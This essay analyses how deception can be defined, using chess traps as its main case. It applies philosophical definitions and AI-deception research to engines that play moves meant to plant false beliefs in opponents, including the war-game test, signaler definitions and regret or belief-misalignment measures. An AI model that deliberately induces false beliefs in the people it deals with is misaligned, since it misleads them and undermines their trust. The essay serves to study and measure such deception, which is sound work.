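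Three programs that did reasonably well elsewhere succeeded in only one of their 60 runs with the mints. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these programs generalized from the early mints, which are harmless. They argue that a more sophisticated program can be easier to deceive this way because it relies on more assumptions about what games are usually like. Extra computing time may not help much. They cite earlier tests in the same competition framework, in which some games remained far harder than others even when programs had considerably more time.

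But a low score does not always mean that a program made a mistake. In DeceptiZelda, the safe exit wins the game. Adding an exit to WaferThinMints reduced the number of programs that reached the maximum score from 26 to 8, apparently because most of them prioritized winning over collecting more points. A program whose objective is to win has not made a mistake by taking a winning exit. The result looks like successful deception only if we assume that the program's objective was to maximize its score.

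Anderson and colleagues write as if games had intentions, but they explain in a footnote that the intentions are the designer's. In chess, the nearest thing to a designer is an opponent who steers the game toward a trap. Sometimes a program errs without anyone steering it, as when the one in Berliner's example misjudged a bishop it was bound to lose. The program's limits explain the error in either case, so we can't tell from those limits alone whether anyone deceived it.

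### What a player would believe after more thought

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs away from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, people have seen all the relevant publicly available information and have had deliberation time "adequate relative to the difficulty" of the question.

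Tarsney wrote the definition for text produced by AI systems. He wanted a test that would not depend on whether such systems have beliefs or intentions, or require regulators to decide which beliefs are true. Researchers could apply the test, at least in principle, by recording what people believe before and after reading a text and then giving them the information and time to reconsider.

We can treat a chess move as a statement. Suppose White is asked in advance about the position after 3...Nd4 and estimates a 50% chance that taking the pawn is a mistake. When an opponent plays the move, White takes it for carelessness and lowers the estimate to 30%. After an hour of study, White would say 95%. The move is deceptive because it pushed White's estimate further from the one White would reach after study. If White would have said 30% from the start, the move does not change the estimate and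 is not deceptive, even though White falls into the same trap.

The "adequate" amount of time in Tarsney's conditions allows only limited computation. His conditions fall well short of perfect reasoning, since people see only what is publicly available, may draw the wrong conclusions from it, may reason badly, and do not have unlimited time. He also wants conditions that researchers could create, or at least approximate. A few minutes would be enough for most players to find the mate in Légal's line. Kramnik might or might not have found 34...Ne3 if he'd had an hour. No amount of time that anyone could provide would be adequate for working out the value of the starting position.

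This means a trap can be too deep to count as deception. If White would still misjudge a position after every reasonable opportunity to study it, then the move that led there has not moved White away from a belief White would otherwise endorse. One could defend this result by saying that such a position is beyond the player's ability. But it also means, oddly, that making a trap harder to see through can eventually make it less deceptive.

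The requirement to provide public information also means that an old trap could count as deceptive when a new one of the same difficulty does not. Annotators have published the refutation of 4.Nxe5 in the Shilling Gambit, so White would have it under semi-ideal conditions and would hardly need to calculate. A newly invented trap appears in no book, so White would have to find the answer unaided. An engine could solve either in seconds, but by "available information" Tarsney mainly means existing records, which don't include an engine's analysis of a new position until someone runs the engine.

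The definition also does not distinguish an engine that plays Légal's sacrifice on its merits from one that plays it because its opponent model predicts that Black will take the queen, since both have the same effect on Black. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that behavioral definitions like this one include relatively simple and harmless cases and fail to capture what people mean by strategic deception. Tarsney could reply that his aim is to protect people from being misled, and that the harm is the same whatever goes on inside the system.

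### Naming a number that is too hard to factor

A player can take advantage of an opponent's limited computation without misleading them. In the factoring game, Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. The winner gets 2 points and the loser gets 1. Bob can see the number, and the number determines its factors, so in ordinary game theory Bob always wins. In practice, Alice can win by sending a number several hundred digits long, which Bob will not finish factoring.

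Eli Ben-Sasson, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced this game as a puzzle about limited reasoning. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, solve it by making computation costly. Each step that a player's computer takes reduces that player's payoff by a small proportion δ. Bob can give up at once and get 1, or factor the number in t steps and get

2(1 − δ)^t.

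If Bob's payoff halves with every second of computing, factoring the number is worthwhile only if he can do it in less than a second. A faster computer completes more steps in that second, so Fortnow and Santhanam give its owner a smaller discount per step, δ.

Fortnow and Santhanam then consider what happens as the penalty for each step of computation keeps shrinking for both players, with Bob's penalty a fixed power of Alice's. If factoring is easy, Bob gets 2 in every equilibrium. If it is hard on average, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sends a long random number and Bob stops immediately without giving an answer. There is also an equilibrium in which Bob wins even when factoring is hard, but they argue that Alice can avoid it because she moves first.

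When Bob gives up, he loses only because he cannot compute something that follows from what he sees. But Alice has not deceived him, because he knows that he cannot factor the number in time and believes nothing false about it. The number gives him almost no usable information about its factors, but it doesn't leave him worse informed than before. So even if Anderson and colleagues are right that unlimited computation would make deception impossible, it does not follow that exploiting a computational limit is always deception.

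Some of the people who lost to Leela at queen odds were in a similar situation. A player who runs short of time in a position they know is winning has reached a limit but has not misjudged anything.

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, describe a game for one player that makes the point in another way. The player sees a random odd number and can say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If p is the probability of being right, answering is better than declining only when

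2p − 1000(1 − p) > 1,

which requires p to be above 99.9%. In ordinary game theory the player should always work out the answer, since computation is free. Halpern and Pass include its cost in the payoff, so that when the number is long enough, the sensible choice is to decline. A player who does so has recognized a limit and avoided a mistake.

A small change to this game can leave Bob with a false belief instead of merely not knowing the answer. Suppose Alice chooses the number n, and Bob relies on a quick test. He checks whether dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1, as it does for every odd prime. Some composite numbers also pass, but among numbers of up to ten digits, they make up fewer than one in 10,000 of those that pass. The smallest is 341, which is 11 × 31. Alice picks a longer number of this kind, and Bob runs the test, answers "prime" and loses $1,000.

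Bob now has a false belief about a number he can see in full, and he could have corrected it by looking for a factor. The test works almost every time on random numbers, but Alice did not choose hers at random. Black makes a similar mistake in Légal's line by assuming that a pinned knight will stay put, which is usually safe. In terms of usable information, both shortcuts help on average but are worse than no shortcut in the case the other player chose.

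A computational definition of deception must therefore require that the target misjudges something and that more computation would have corrected the misjudgement. Légal's sacrifice and the Shilling Gambit can then count as deception, but the original factoring game does not.

### Whose computing power sets the standard

A definition that refers to "more computation" has to specify how much. It cannot mean the amount the players actually used, since that amount produced their current beliefs. If it means unlimited computation, every wrong belief about a position qualifies, including beliefs that no person or machine could correct. In the Muzio Gambit, for example, White may sincerely think the attack is winning and convince Black of it. If the attack is unsound for reasons that neither player could ever find, it would be strange to say that Black could have known better.

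We could use the knowledge of the player who sets the trap as the standard, so that players can deceive an opponent only about something they have worked out. This definition excludes the Muzio and includes the Shilling Gambit when Black knows the main line. Black need not be the stronger player, since a weak player who has spent an evening with an engine can set a trap for a much stronger one who has only ten minutes on the clock. The definition depends on how much computation each side has put into that position, including any done for them.

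A third possible definition depends on what a typical person would have worked out. European Union law takes this approach to a similar problem. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader who gives important information in an unclear or unintelligible way can commit a misleading omission, just as if the trader had left it out. The omission must be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, so the seller with the fee formula could be liable if such a person could not follow it. If a practice foreseeably affects only a particularly vulnerable group, for example because of age or credulity, the standard is the average member of that group. Similarly, we might judge a trap at a beginners' chess tournament by what the average beginner would see. But chess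 players, unlike traders, have no duty to inform the other side clearly.

Tarsney's approach compares people with themselves, so it can account for a particular player's skill. It also matches how players talk when they say they should have seen a move. It is harder to apply to programs, because different ways of giving a program more computation can lead to different answers. Ramanujan and colleagues' sampling program usually failed to recognize the deeper traps even with extra trials, and searching deeper did not correct Stockfish's evaluation of Hazai's queen offer. A person who notices that the pawns are about to seal the board can correct the mistake with very little calculation. If the standard is the same program running for longer, the queen offer may not count as deceiving Stockfish. It does count if the standard also allows a better method, but then we have to decide which methods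 Stockfish could have used.

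## Definitions that require an intended false belief

A computational definition is mainly about the player who makes the mistake, whether we compare Stockfish with a longer search or with a better method. Most philosophers who define deception pay at least as much attention to what the other player is trying to do. James Edwin Mahon surveys their work in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

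On what has been called the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A dictionary definition that leaves out intention is too broad. It would count Steffi as deceiving Paul when she tells him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and doesn't realize that he now expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that deception can be unintended, and *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* defends that view, but most would say that Steffi has only misled Paul.

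The traditional definition of deception requires neither a hidden fact nor a statement. In one of Kant's examples, someone tries to catch a thief by packing a bag as though leaving on a holiday. The thief draws the wrong conclusion, although nobody has told him anything. A chess move could deceive an opponent in the same way.

Philosophers have amended the traditional definition in several ways. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. Michael didn't believe Gertrude was wrong, so the traditional definition does not cover him. Thomas Carson offers a version that does, because it requires only that the deceiver not believe what the target comes to believe. Another of Carson's versions also covers people who keep a target in a false belief that the target would otherwise have given up.

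Mahon's own definition requires the deceiver to produce the evidence on which the other person bases the false belief. Andrew does not deceive Ben if he makes him believe that there are vampires in England by operating on Ben's brain, or by getting him to read someone else's book arguing that there are. But if Andrew writes such a book himself to convince Ben, and it works, he has deceived him.

### The two traps under the traditional definition

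Suppose Black knows the main line of the Shilling Gambit and plays 3...Nd4 so that White will think the e5 pawn is free. If White takes the pawn for that reason, every part of the traditional definition holds. White's belief is false, Black knows it is false, and Black caused it by moving the knight off c6, since White could see before then that taking the pawn would cost a knight.

White will take the pawn because White believes it is free. If Black relies on this, Black intends that belief as a means to the capture, even if the capture is all Black ultimately wants.

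"Deceive" is a success verb, so the false belief must arise, though it need not last. In *Learn the best opening traps*, Friedel (2020) recalls trying the gambit against the master David Levy in a car, without a board. Levy took the pawn and believed for about one move that it was free, but he quickly saw the idea, answered the queen's attack with 5.Bxf7+ and went on to win. Friedel also tried to deceive the 16-year-old Nigel Short with the gambit but failed, as Short grinned and took the knight instead.

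In Légal's line, White's move causes Black to believe that it is safe to take the queen. Whether White deceived Black depends on why White played 5.Nxe5. A player who expects 5...dxe5 and is content to win a pawn does not intend Black to form this false belief, even if Black then takes the queen. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen 2018) describes a similar case, in which Paul sets out to make Mary like him and gives her some false beliefs along the way. Cohen says that Paul has not deceived Mary, because he did not intend her to have those beliefs.

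A player who chooses 5.Nxe5 in the hope of 5...Bxd1 intends the false belief. The same move in the same position can therefore be deceptive or not, depending on the player's intent, and an observer cannot tell which because the move is good either way. The Shilling Gambit is easier to judge, because someone who understands 3...Nd4 has little reason to play it except the hope that White will make a mistake.

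### Which belief is false

The belief that the pawn is free is a belief about the position, and it is false whether the position is won, drawn or lost with best play, because after 4...Qg5 White cannot keep the pawn without losing something worth more. A belief that taking the pawn is not a mistake would be harder to assess, because the game might be a draw with best play whether or not White takes it.

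White may also believe that Black has blundered. This is partly right about the move, since no annotator recommends 3...Nd4 on its merits, and White is wrong only about why it is bad. But the belief is false about Black if Black left the pawn unguarded on purpose. In Légal's line, the corresponding belief about White is wrong about both the move and the player, because 5.Nxe5 is neither a bad move nor an oversight.

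What a player has overlooked isn't visible on the board, so a trap that gives a false sign of an oversight can count as deception under an informational definition. In a case reprinted in Winter's *Chess Cunning, Gamesmanship and Skulduggery*, the false sign was itself a move. Jackson Showalter, playing by correspondence, wanted his opponent to put a knight on c4. According to the annotator W. H. K. Pollock, he therefore delayed moving his queen to f5 and first made a move that seemed to prevent the knight move, which gave his opponent the idea. The knight soon went to c4, and Showalter announced mate in seven. If Pollock was right, the opponent drew a false conclusion about what Showalter feared without seeing or hearing him.

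Most traps involve no such sign. Black doesn't mention having seen 4...Qg5. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that keeping an intention to oneself is not enough for deception, even if the other person forms a false belief about it. In his example, Nicole needs a shelf and could buy one, but turns to a neighbor who is recovering from a stroke and used to take pride in his carpentry. The neighbor thinks she wants his help, but she wants to help him. Cohen holds that she has not deceived him, because neighbors have no clear expectation that people will disclose such motives.

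Chess players have even less reason to expect disclosure. If Cohen is right, an informational definition can count Showalter's move as deception because the opponent's state of mind is hidden, but it can't count a bait played without any false sign. One could reject his conclusion because Nicole foresaw the neighbor's false belief, but then any chess player who correctly expected an opponent to misread the purpose of a move would also be a deceiver.

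White might also believe "I have seen everything that matters". This belief is false in both traps, but the other player probably doesn't cause it. Players who hold it bring it to the game themselves, and often players don't hold it. For example, a player with ten seconds left may take the pawn knowing that there could be a catch.

White may also never think about 4...Qg5. White is then ignorant of the move but not mistaken about it, like Bob in the factoring game, and on Mahon's view keeping someone ignorant is not deceiving them. White forms a false belief only on concluding that the pawn is free.

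The traditional definition also treats belief as all or nothing. Suppose White thinks there is a 60% chance that the pawn is free and takes it on those odds. If the pawn is not free, it is unclear whether White had a false belief or lost a reasonable gamble.

### Whether a legal move is evidence

Under Mahon's evidence requirement, 3...Nd4 deceives White only if it gives White evidence that the pawn is safe to take. In one sense it does, because players learn from experience that unguarded pawns are usually safe to take, and Black leaves the pawn unguarded by moving the knight. Black has produced this evidence, as Andrew does by writing his book. A player who does nothing while an opponent convinces himself to make a bad capture has not produced any evidence.

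But the position that suggests the pawn is free also determines that it is not. Ben could study Andrew's book for years without learning from it that vampires do not exist, whereas White could find 4...Qg5 by looking at the board. A position can never be misleading evidence about itself if White's evidence includes everything that follows from what White sees, but it often can be if that evidence includes only what White has worked out. The evidence requirement therefore raises again the disagreement between informational and computational definitions, which the traditional definition does not settle.

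A move is also evidence about the player who made it. A strong player who leaves a pawn unguarded has probably noticed, which gives a good opponent a reason not to take it. The English master Gerald Abrahams, in a passage that Winter reprints, writes that one plays chess assuming the opponent sees everything, and that "trap" is therefore not a good chess term.

### Tempting someone and misleading them

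Cohen would call 3...Nd4 manipulation at most. In his 2018 paper, he argues that people can intentionally cause false beliefs without deceiving anyone, and he gives two examples in which he sees no untruth. In one, a drug company makes its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm, and buyers wrongly conclude that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. In the other, a seller makes a house smell of pine, and buyers overvalue it.

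He says deception leads judgment astray by giving it false content, while manipulation does so by interfering with how it works. Deception therefore requires communicating a falsehood that the other person takes to justify the belief. The falsehood can be communicated without words. Packing a bag, in Kant's example, qualifies because people commonly understand it to mean that someone is about to leave. Neither the color of a pill nor a knight on d4 has a commonly understood meaning of this kind.

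In another of Cohen's examples, a doctor tells a patient the whole truth in so much detail that the patient predictably misunderstands it. Cohen thinks it defies common sense to call this deception. This example is even closer to chess, because everything about a chess position is also visible to the players but may be too complicated for them to take in.

It isn't clear that a bait interferes with anyone's judgment. White sensibly assumes that unguarded pawns are usually safe to take, and 3...Nd4 presents an exception without making White reason any worse than usual. Reasoning that works normally but starts from an unrepresentative case looks more like what Cohen calls deception than what he calls manipulation. Kant's thief was careless, since a more cautious thief would have waited to see the owner leave. But misleading evidence generally works best on people who don't check it, so the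 target's carelessness doesn't distinguish manipulation from deception.

Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, agrees with Cohen that some people who intentionally cause false beliefs are manipulating rather than deceiving. He rejects Cohen's definition because it excludes clear instances of deception, and defends one based on evidence. Under his definition, whether leaving a pawn unguarded in chess counts as deception depends on whether an unguarded pawn is evidence that it can be taken safely.

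White usually takes the pawn because of a false belief about what will follow, so the temptation works through a mistake. Some would still say that Black merely tempts White. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) lists tempting alongside deception as a form of manipulation, and one can tempt people without misleading them. Someone who offers cake to a friend on a diet causes no false belief about the cake. If White saw 4...Qg5 and took the pawn anyway out of greed, Black would only have tempted White.

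### Adding a sigh

As a teenager, Friedel won about a dozen games with the Shilling Gambit. He says he would pick up the knight carelessly, start to put it on b4, look alarmed, and then place it on d4 with an unhappy face. After the queen move, he would glance at f7 and pretend to hide his horror, so that his opponent would feel clever about spotting 5.Nxf7.

Friedel's performance adds false evidence, which the move lacks. By common understanding, a look of alarm right after a move means "I have made a mistake", and Friedel knew that he had not made the mistake his opponent had in mind. He produced the evidence himself, and it concerned something his opponent could not observe. The traditional definition, the evidence requirement, Cohen's account and an informational definition all classify a successful performance as deception, whatever they imply about the move alone.

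A rough calculation shows why a feigned sigh can help Black. Suppose White doesn't examine the position and relies on experience, estimating that an unguarded pawn is free eight times in ten against a careless player and once in ten against a careful one. If Black is equally likely to be either, the chance that this pawn is free is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. If the sigh convinces White that Black is 90% likely to be careless, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. White may then take a pawn White would otherwise have left, although the position is the same.

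False signs can also stop an opponent from calculating. Winter quotes the Czech grandmaster Luděk Pachman on a game against Zbigniew Doda in Havana in 1965. Pachman had a nearly hopeless position and saw one chance, which depended on Doda capturing a pawn. A short check would have shown Doda that the capture was dangerous. Pachman still had more than an hour for 13 moves, but he spent an hour at the board thinking about other things so that leaving the pawn undefended would look like a blunder in time trouble. Doda glanced at the clock, thought for no more than 30 seconds and took the pawn. Pachman gave up a knight for a strong attack and won.

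Pachman really had only three minutes left, just as the bag in Kant's example really is packed, but Doda was wrong about the reason. Doda had plenty of time and could have worked out the danger, but his false belief about Pachman apparently persuaded him that he didn't need to. So although the pawn and the clock were in plain view, the trap combined a limit on Doda's calculation with deception about Pachman's hidden state of mind.

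### Intention in an engine

Whether an engine has intentions or beliefs is disputed. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) avoids the dispute by defining both through behavior. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring its strategy to some alternative. Roughly, the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.

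Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. Unlike the traditional definition, this one requires S to intend T's decision but not T's belief.

The main example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

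If a weak S retreats, T attacks and S earns 1. If a weak S defends, T takes it for strong and does not attack, and S earns 2. T has a false belief in the second case because it acts as though it had observed strength, and it would have attacked had it observed weakness. S knows that it is weak. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and earn 3, so it defends to avoid the attack. All the conditions hold, so S deceives T.

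We can apply the test to the simplified Shilling Gambit used earlier. The scores are illustrative and give Black's advantage in pawns.

| Black's move | White takes on e5 | White leaves the pawn |
|---|---|---|
| 3...Nd4 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 3...Nf6 | +2 | 0 |

Suppose an engine's opponent model correctly predicts that White will take the pawn after 3...Nd4 and leave it after 3...Nf6. The engine plays 3...Nd4 to get +2. If White were certain to take the pawn either way, the engine would be just as happy with 3...Nf6, so it intends the capture. White acts as though the capture were safe and would not have taken the pawn if White had learned that it was unsafe. The engine plays as though the capture were a mistake. It therefore deceives White about whether the capture is safe.

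A minimax engine would choose 3...Nf6, because that move has the better worst-case result. White would leave the pawn alone and have no false belief for the engine to exploit.

In Légal's line, a minimax engine plays 5.Nxe5, and Black may well take the queen. Black then has a false belief that the engine doesn't share. But the engine chose the move for its score after 5...dxe5, which leaves the queen alone, and not to induce the capture. Under a definition that requires an intended false belief, the engine has not deceived Black.

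The test gives a strange result for a bait version of the same trap. With a black knight on c6, 5.Nxe5 loses a piece unless Black takes the queen, and an engine might play it only because its opponent model predicts that Black will. If Black were certain to take the queen whatever White played, the engine would still not switch to a quiet move, because it would then lose its queen without giving mate. Read literally, the test implies that the engine doesn't intend Black to take the queen, even though it plays 5.Nxe5 for exactly that purpose. The problem arises because the value of a reply in chess depends on the move before it. It doesn't arise in the war game, where S benefits from not being attacked whatever it does.

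The earlier check, which puts the strongest reply into the opponent model, gives a more sensible answer. With that reply in the model, the engine would have no reason to play 5.Nxe5, so it played the move because its opponent model predicted the capture.

The traditional definition is more demanding because it requires the deceiver to intend a false belief. An engine that predicts only how often people play each move has information about what White will do, but not why. An engine that uses opponent-model search also models White's evaluation function, so it can represent something like a mistaken opinion of White's and exploit it. If any chess engine intends a false belief, one that uses opponent-model search is the better candidate.

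There is less doubt about intention when the player is a person. McShane, writing about grandmaster David Smerdon's book on swindles, reports Smerdon's advice that the best practical chance in a bad position may not be the engine's first choice. In one of his own games, Smerdon could have stopped White's attack and lost slowly. Instead he played the feeble-looking 1...h5, which let White continue the attack and run into a forced mate, with the pawn on the h-file helping to trap the white king. If he had picked the move from an engine's list because it was tricky, the intention would still have been his, and the engine would only have supplied the scores.

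Suppose an engine scores two moves equally, and a player chooses the one that most opponents answer badly, without finding out why. This player cannot know which false belief the move will cause. Carson's version for people like Michael fits this player better than the traditional definition does, because it doesn't require the deceiver to know that the belief is false.

Sahbane and colleagues also tested two ways of preventing deception. One was to train S as though its action could not affect T's decision. This produced honest play in the war game, but S learned nothing in a second game, where it could earn points only by influencing T's decision. The other was to check each new strategy and reject it if it was deceptive. This worked in both games, but the check went through every possible situation, which would be impossible in chess.

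The check also compares each strategy with a reference strategy known to be safe. For a chess engine, the natural reference would be minimax play. The first method makes no sense for chess, because an engine would have no objective left if its moves could not affect the opponent's replies.

### Agreeing to be outplayed

Chess players know that their opponents will set traps, and they play anyway. One could argue that nobody can deceive a person who has accepted this. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, made a similar argument about lying. He held that a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely, so one cannot lie to people who have openly or tacitly consented to hear untruths. Critics reply that this defines lying too narrowly and so excuses some untruths that deserve blame.

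Carson reaches a similar result for hardened negotiators. On his account, if both routinely misstate their highest price and each knows the other does, neither guarantees the truth of what they say, so neither lies. But such negotiators probably don't believe each other either. If no false belief arises, the traditional definition already implies that there is no deception, without any mention of consent. After 3...Nd4, by contrast, White knows that chess players set traps and still believes this pawn is safe to take.

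Cohen (2023) reports a very common view that deception is possible only where people vouch for the truth of what they communicate. Chess players don't vouch for anything by moving a piece, so on this view an ordinary move could never deceive. But poker players don't vouch for anything by betting either, and economists such as Sobel treat bluffing as a form of deception. Poker players also accept bluffs on the same terms as chess players accept traps, so anyone who argues that consent keeps the Shilling Gambit from being deceptive would have to say the same of a bluff.

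Consent bears more clearly on whether deception is wrong. In his 2018 paper, Cohen says that we have a stricter duty not to tell people falsehoods than to make sure they judge soundly, and that we may have no duty to do the latter. An opponent who agrees to a game releases the other player from any duty to make sure the opponent judges the moves soundly.

Players disagree about what else they have agreed to. Abrahams describes a friend at the 1929 British Championship who stared at a bad position with a despairing face until he was short of time, then fumblingly set a trap and escaped with a draw. Winter identifies the friend as W. A. Fairhurst. Fairhurst had also thought of touching a piece and drawing back his hand, as Légal is said to have done, but rejected that as sharp practice. Wilhelm Steinitz, the world champion, had written in 1887 that "unscrupulous trickery, deception and fraud"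 must be driven out of chess. Steinitz and Fairhurst might have disagreed about whether decent play allows a despairing face, but they could still have agreed that it deceived the opponent.

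## Definitions that measure gains and losses

Fairhurst deliberately put on his despairing face. A purpose is much harder to establish for an engine, and some researchers define deception without requiring one. Their definitions depend on how a message or move affects the other party's beliefs and who gains from it.

### Deception without intention

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, survey the research on deceptive AI systems and take their definition from the study of animal signals. A hoverfly's stripes lead birds to treat it as a wasp and leave it alone, although the fly intends nothing. In the definition, a signaler sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if:

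- the action brings the signaler an actual or potential gain;
- the action is a rational response to the belief "under some bounded rationality or decision model";
- the belief differs from what the signaler believes, whether or not it is false.

The definition does not require a hidden fact, and its clause about bounded rationality lets it cover mistakes of calculation. A perfect reasoner would never take the queen in Légal's line, but taking it is reasonable for a player who has looked only one or two half-moves ahead and sees a queen won for a knight.

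In the Shilling Gambit, the signal is 3...Nd4. White comes to believe the pawn on e5 is free and sensibly takes it. Black gains from the capture and knows it is a mistake, so all the conditions hold.

The conditions also hold when a minimax engine plays 5.Nxe5 in Légal's line and Black takes the queen. The engine gains, the capture makes sense to a player who has not seen the mate, and the engine's own search scores the capture as losing for Black. The definition refers to the signaler's belief, which is odd because it is meant to avoid mental states, but an engine's score can stand in for a belief. The engine's lack of an opponent model makes no difference, because none of the conditions concerns the reason for the move.

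The definition excludes the factoring game, in which Bob gives up on a number he cannot factor. Alice gains, but she and Bob agree that he could not have factored it in time.

On the other hand, the definition counts almost every ordinary blunder as a case of deception. Suppose Black plays the solid 3...Nf6 and White overlooks a simple threat and loses a piece. White thought the position was safe, Black knew it wasn't, and Black gained. Under the formal conditions, 3...Nf6 was deceptive. Chen and colleagues also write that a deceptive signal systematically induces false beliefs, which would exclude this case, but they do not list that among the formal conditions.

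A player can count as deceived even when their belief is correct. Suppose White plays the Muzio Gambit, believing the attack wins, and Black takes the knight, believing it doesn't. Black is right, but makes a mistake ten moves later and loses. Black still counts as deceived, because White gained from the capture, Black acted reasonably, and their beliefs differed.

### Signs of a strategy

Chen and colleagues have a way of narrowing the definition, which they introduce to separate deception from the errors of language models. A model may invent a reference to a paper that does not exist, and a user may be impressed by it. They call this deception only if the model exploits such errors as a strategy, and they look for three signs:

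- Adaptivity: the signal becomes more likely as its utility to the signaler rises.
- Reproducibility: the signal recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time.
- Causal impact: the signal changes what the receiver believes and does, which an experimenter can check by intervening.

An engine that plays 3...Nd4 because of its opponent model clearly shows adaptivity. With the earlier illustrative scores, it switches from 3...Nf6 to 3...Nd4 once it estimates the chance that White will capture the pawn at above 20%. It will repeat that choice whenever it makes the same estimate, and if it revises the estimate after each success, its preference for 3...Nd4 will grow stronger. The move also has causal impact, because White would not have taken the pawn after 3...Nf6.

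A minimax engine's 5.Nxe5 is reproducible too, at least in the sense that the engine will keep playing it. It has causal impact, because Black could not have taken the queen if White had played h2–h3. The move is adaptive if utility means the engine's score against the best reply, because the engine is more likely to play it when that score goes up. But it is not adaptive if utility means what the engine gains from a false belief, because the engine is no more likely to play it if more opponents take the queen or if taking the queen loses faster.

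The narrower reading fits better with Chen and colleagues' account of "bullshit", meaning speech that is indifferent to the truth. They argue that any benefit the speaker gets from it is a by-product, not the result of a learned or optimized strategy. When a minimax engine mates an opponent who took the queen, its benefit is also a by-product. But they describe such benefits as coincidental, and the engine benefits regularly, because it will play 5.Nxe5 at every opportunity and a fairly steady share of opponents will take the queen.

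An engine trained like AlphaZero is a harder case. Training may have strengthened its preference for a sacrifice because earlier versions of itself defended badly against it. The engine can then show all the signs, even on the narrower reading, without predicting anything about its current opponent.

### Measuring the listener's loss

Another approach ignores the signaler's gain and measures how much worse off the listener is. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a seller, Sam, who knows all about a house, and a buyer, Luca, who must decide whether to visit it. Sam mentions some of the house's features. Luca updates his beliefs based on how truthful he assumes Sam is, then does whatever looks best.

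They do not equate deception with false statements. Sam cannot describe everything, a true statement can mislead, and a false one can bring a badly informed buyer closer to the truth. What matters is whether Luca would have done better if he had never heard from Sam. Their measure, which they call regret, is printed as

Regret = (Luca's expected reward if he acts on his beliefs after Sam's messages) − (his expected reward if he acts on his earlier beliefs),

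added up over the whole interaction.

The text defines Sam as deceptive if regret is positive and altruistic if it is negative, but the printed formula has the opposite sign. Suppose Luca would have stayed at home and got 0, but Sam's description persuades him to visit an unsuitable house, which gives him −2. The printed formula gives −2 − 0 = −2, which would make Sam altruistic. Reversing the subtraction gives +2, which agrees with the text.

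The reward can be whatever Luca cares about, including the accuracy of his beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore computed one regret from the task's outcome and another from accuracy, and combined the two with regression. They asked 50 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how deceptive a speaker was in ten examples each of a house sale, a nutritionist's consultation and small talk between colleagues. The table shows how well each measure correlated with those ratings. A perfect correlation would be 1.

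| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings followed the damage to the listener's beliefs more closely than the damage to the outcome. The combined measure did best, as expected when regression sets the weights. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.37, so it accounts for only about 14% of their variation.

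A follow-up drops outcomes altogether. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure called belief misalignment:

(distance of the listener's final beliefs from the truth − distance of the initial beliefs from the truth) / number of messages.

The researchers compared belief misalignment with a redefined version of regret that adds up how far each message moved the listener's beliefs in any direction. This version is flawed because an honest message that corrects a mistake also raises the score. Twenty people rated 60 dialogues between language models. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings, compared with 0.738 for the redefined regret and 0.609 for a count of false statements. Both belief measures did better than the count, but with 60 dialogues, the gap between the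 two is too small to prove much.

In every scenario in both studies, the speaker knew something the listener could not observe. Sam had been inside the house, and the bargainers in the 2025 study had private instructions. Nobody rated a case in which the listener could see everything relevant but failed to work out what it implied. The correlations are therefore evidence about how people judge misleading descriptions, but they do not show whether people would judge 3...Nd4 the same way.

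### When one player's gain is the other's loss

Chess is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss, which causes trouble for any definition of deception based on the other party's losses. Suppose Black expects a quiet move in a level position, but White plays a move that wins a pawn by force. Black understands it at once and gives the best reply, but still ends up a pawn down. If deception is measured by regret, the difference between what Black expected and what Black gets, then White has deceived Black even though Black believes nothing false, and every surprisingly strong move would be deceptive.

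With exact game values, a best move does not lower the opponent's prospects, because the value of the position already accounts for that move. The opponent's prospects are lower only compared with what they would be after a weaker move. A loss-based definition therefore has to specify what the loss is measured against.

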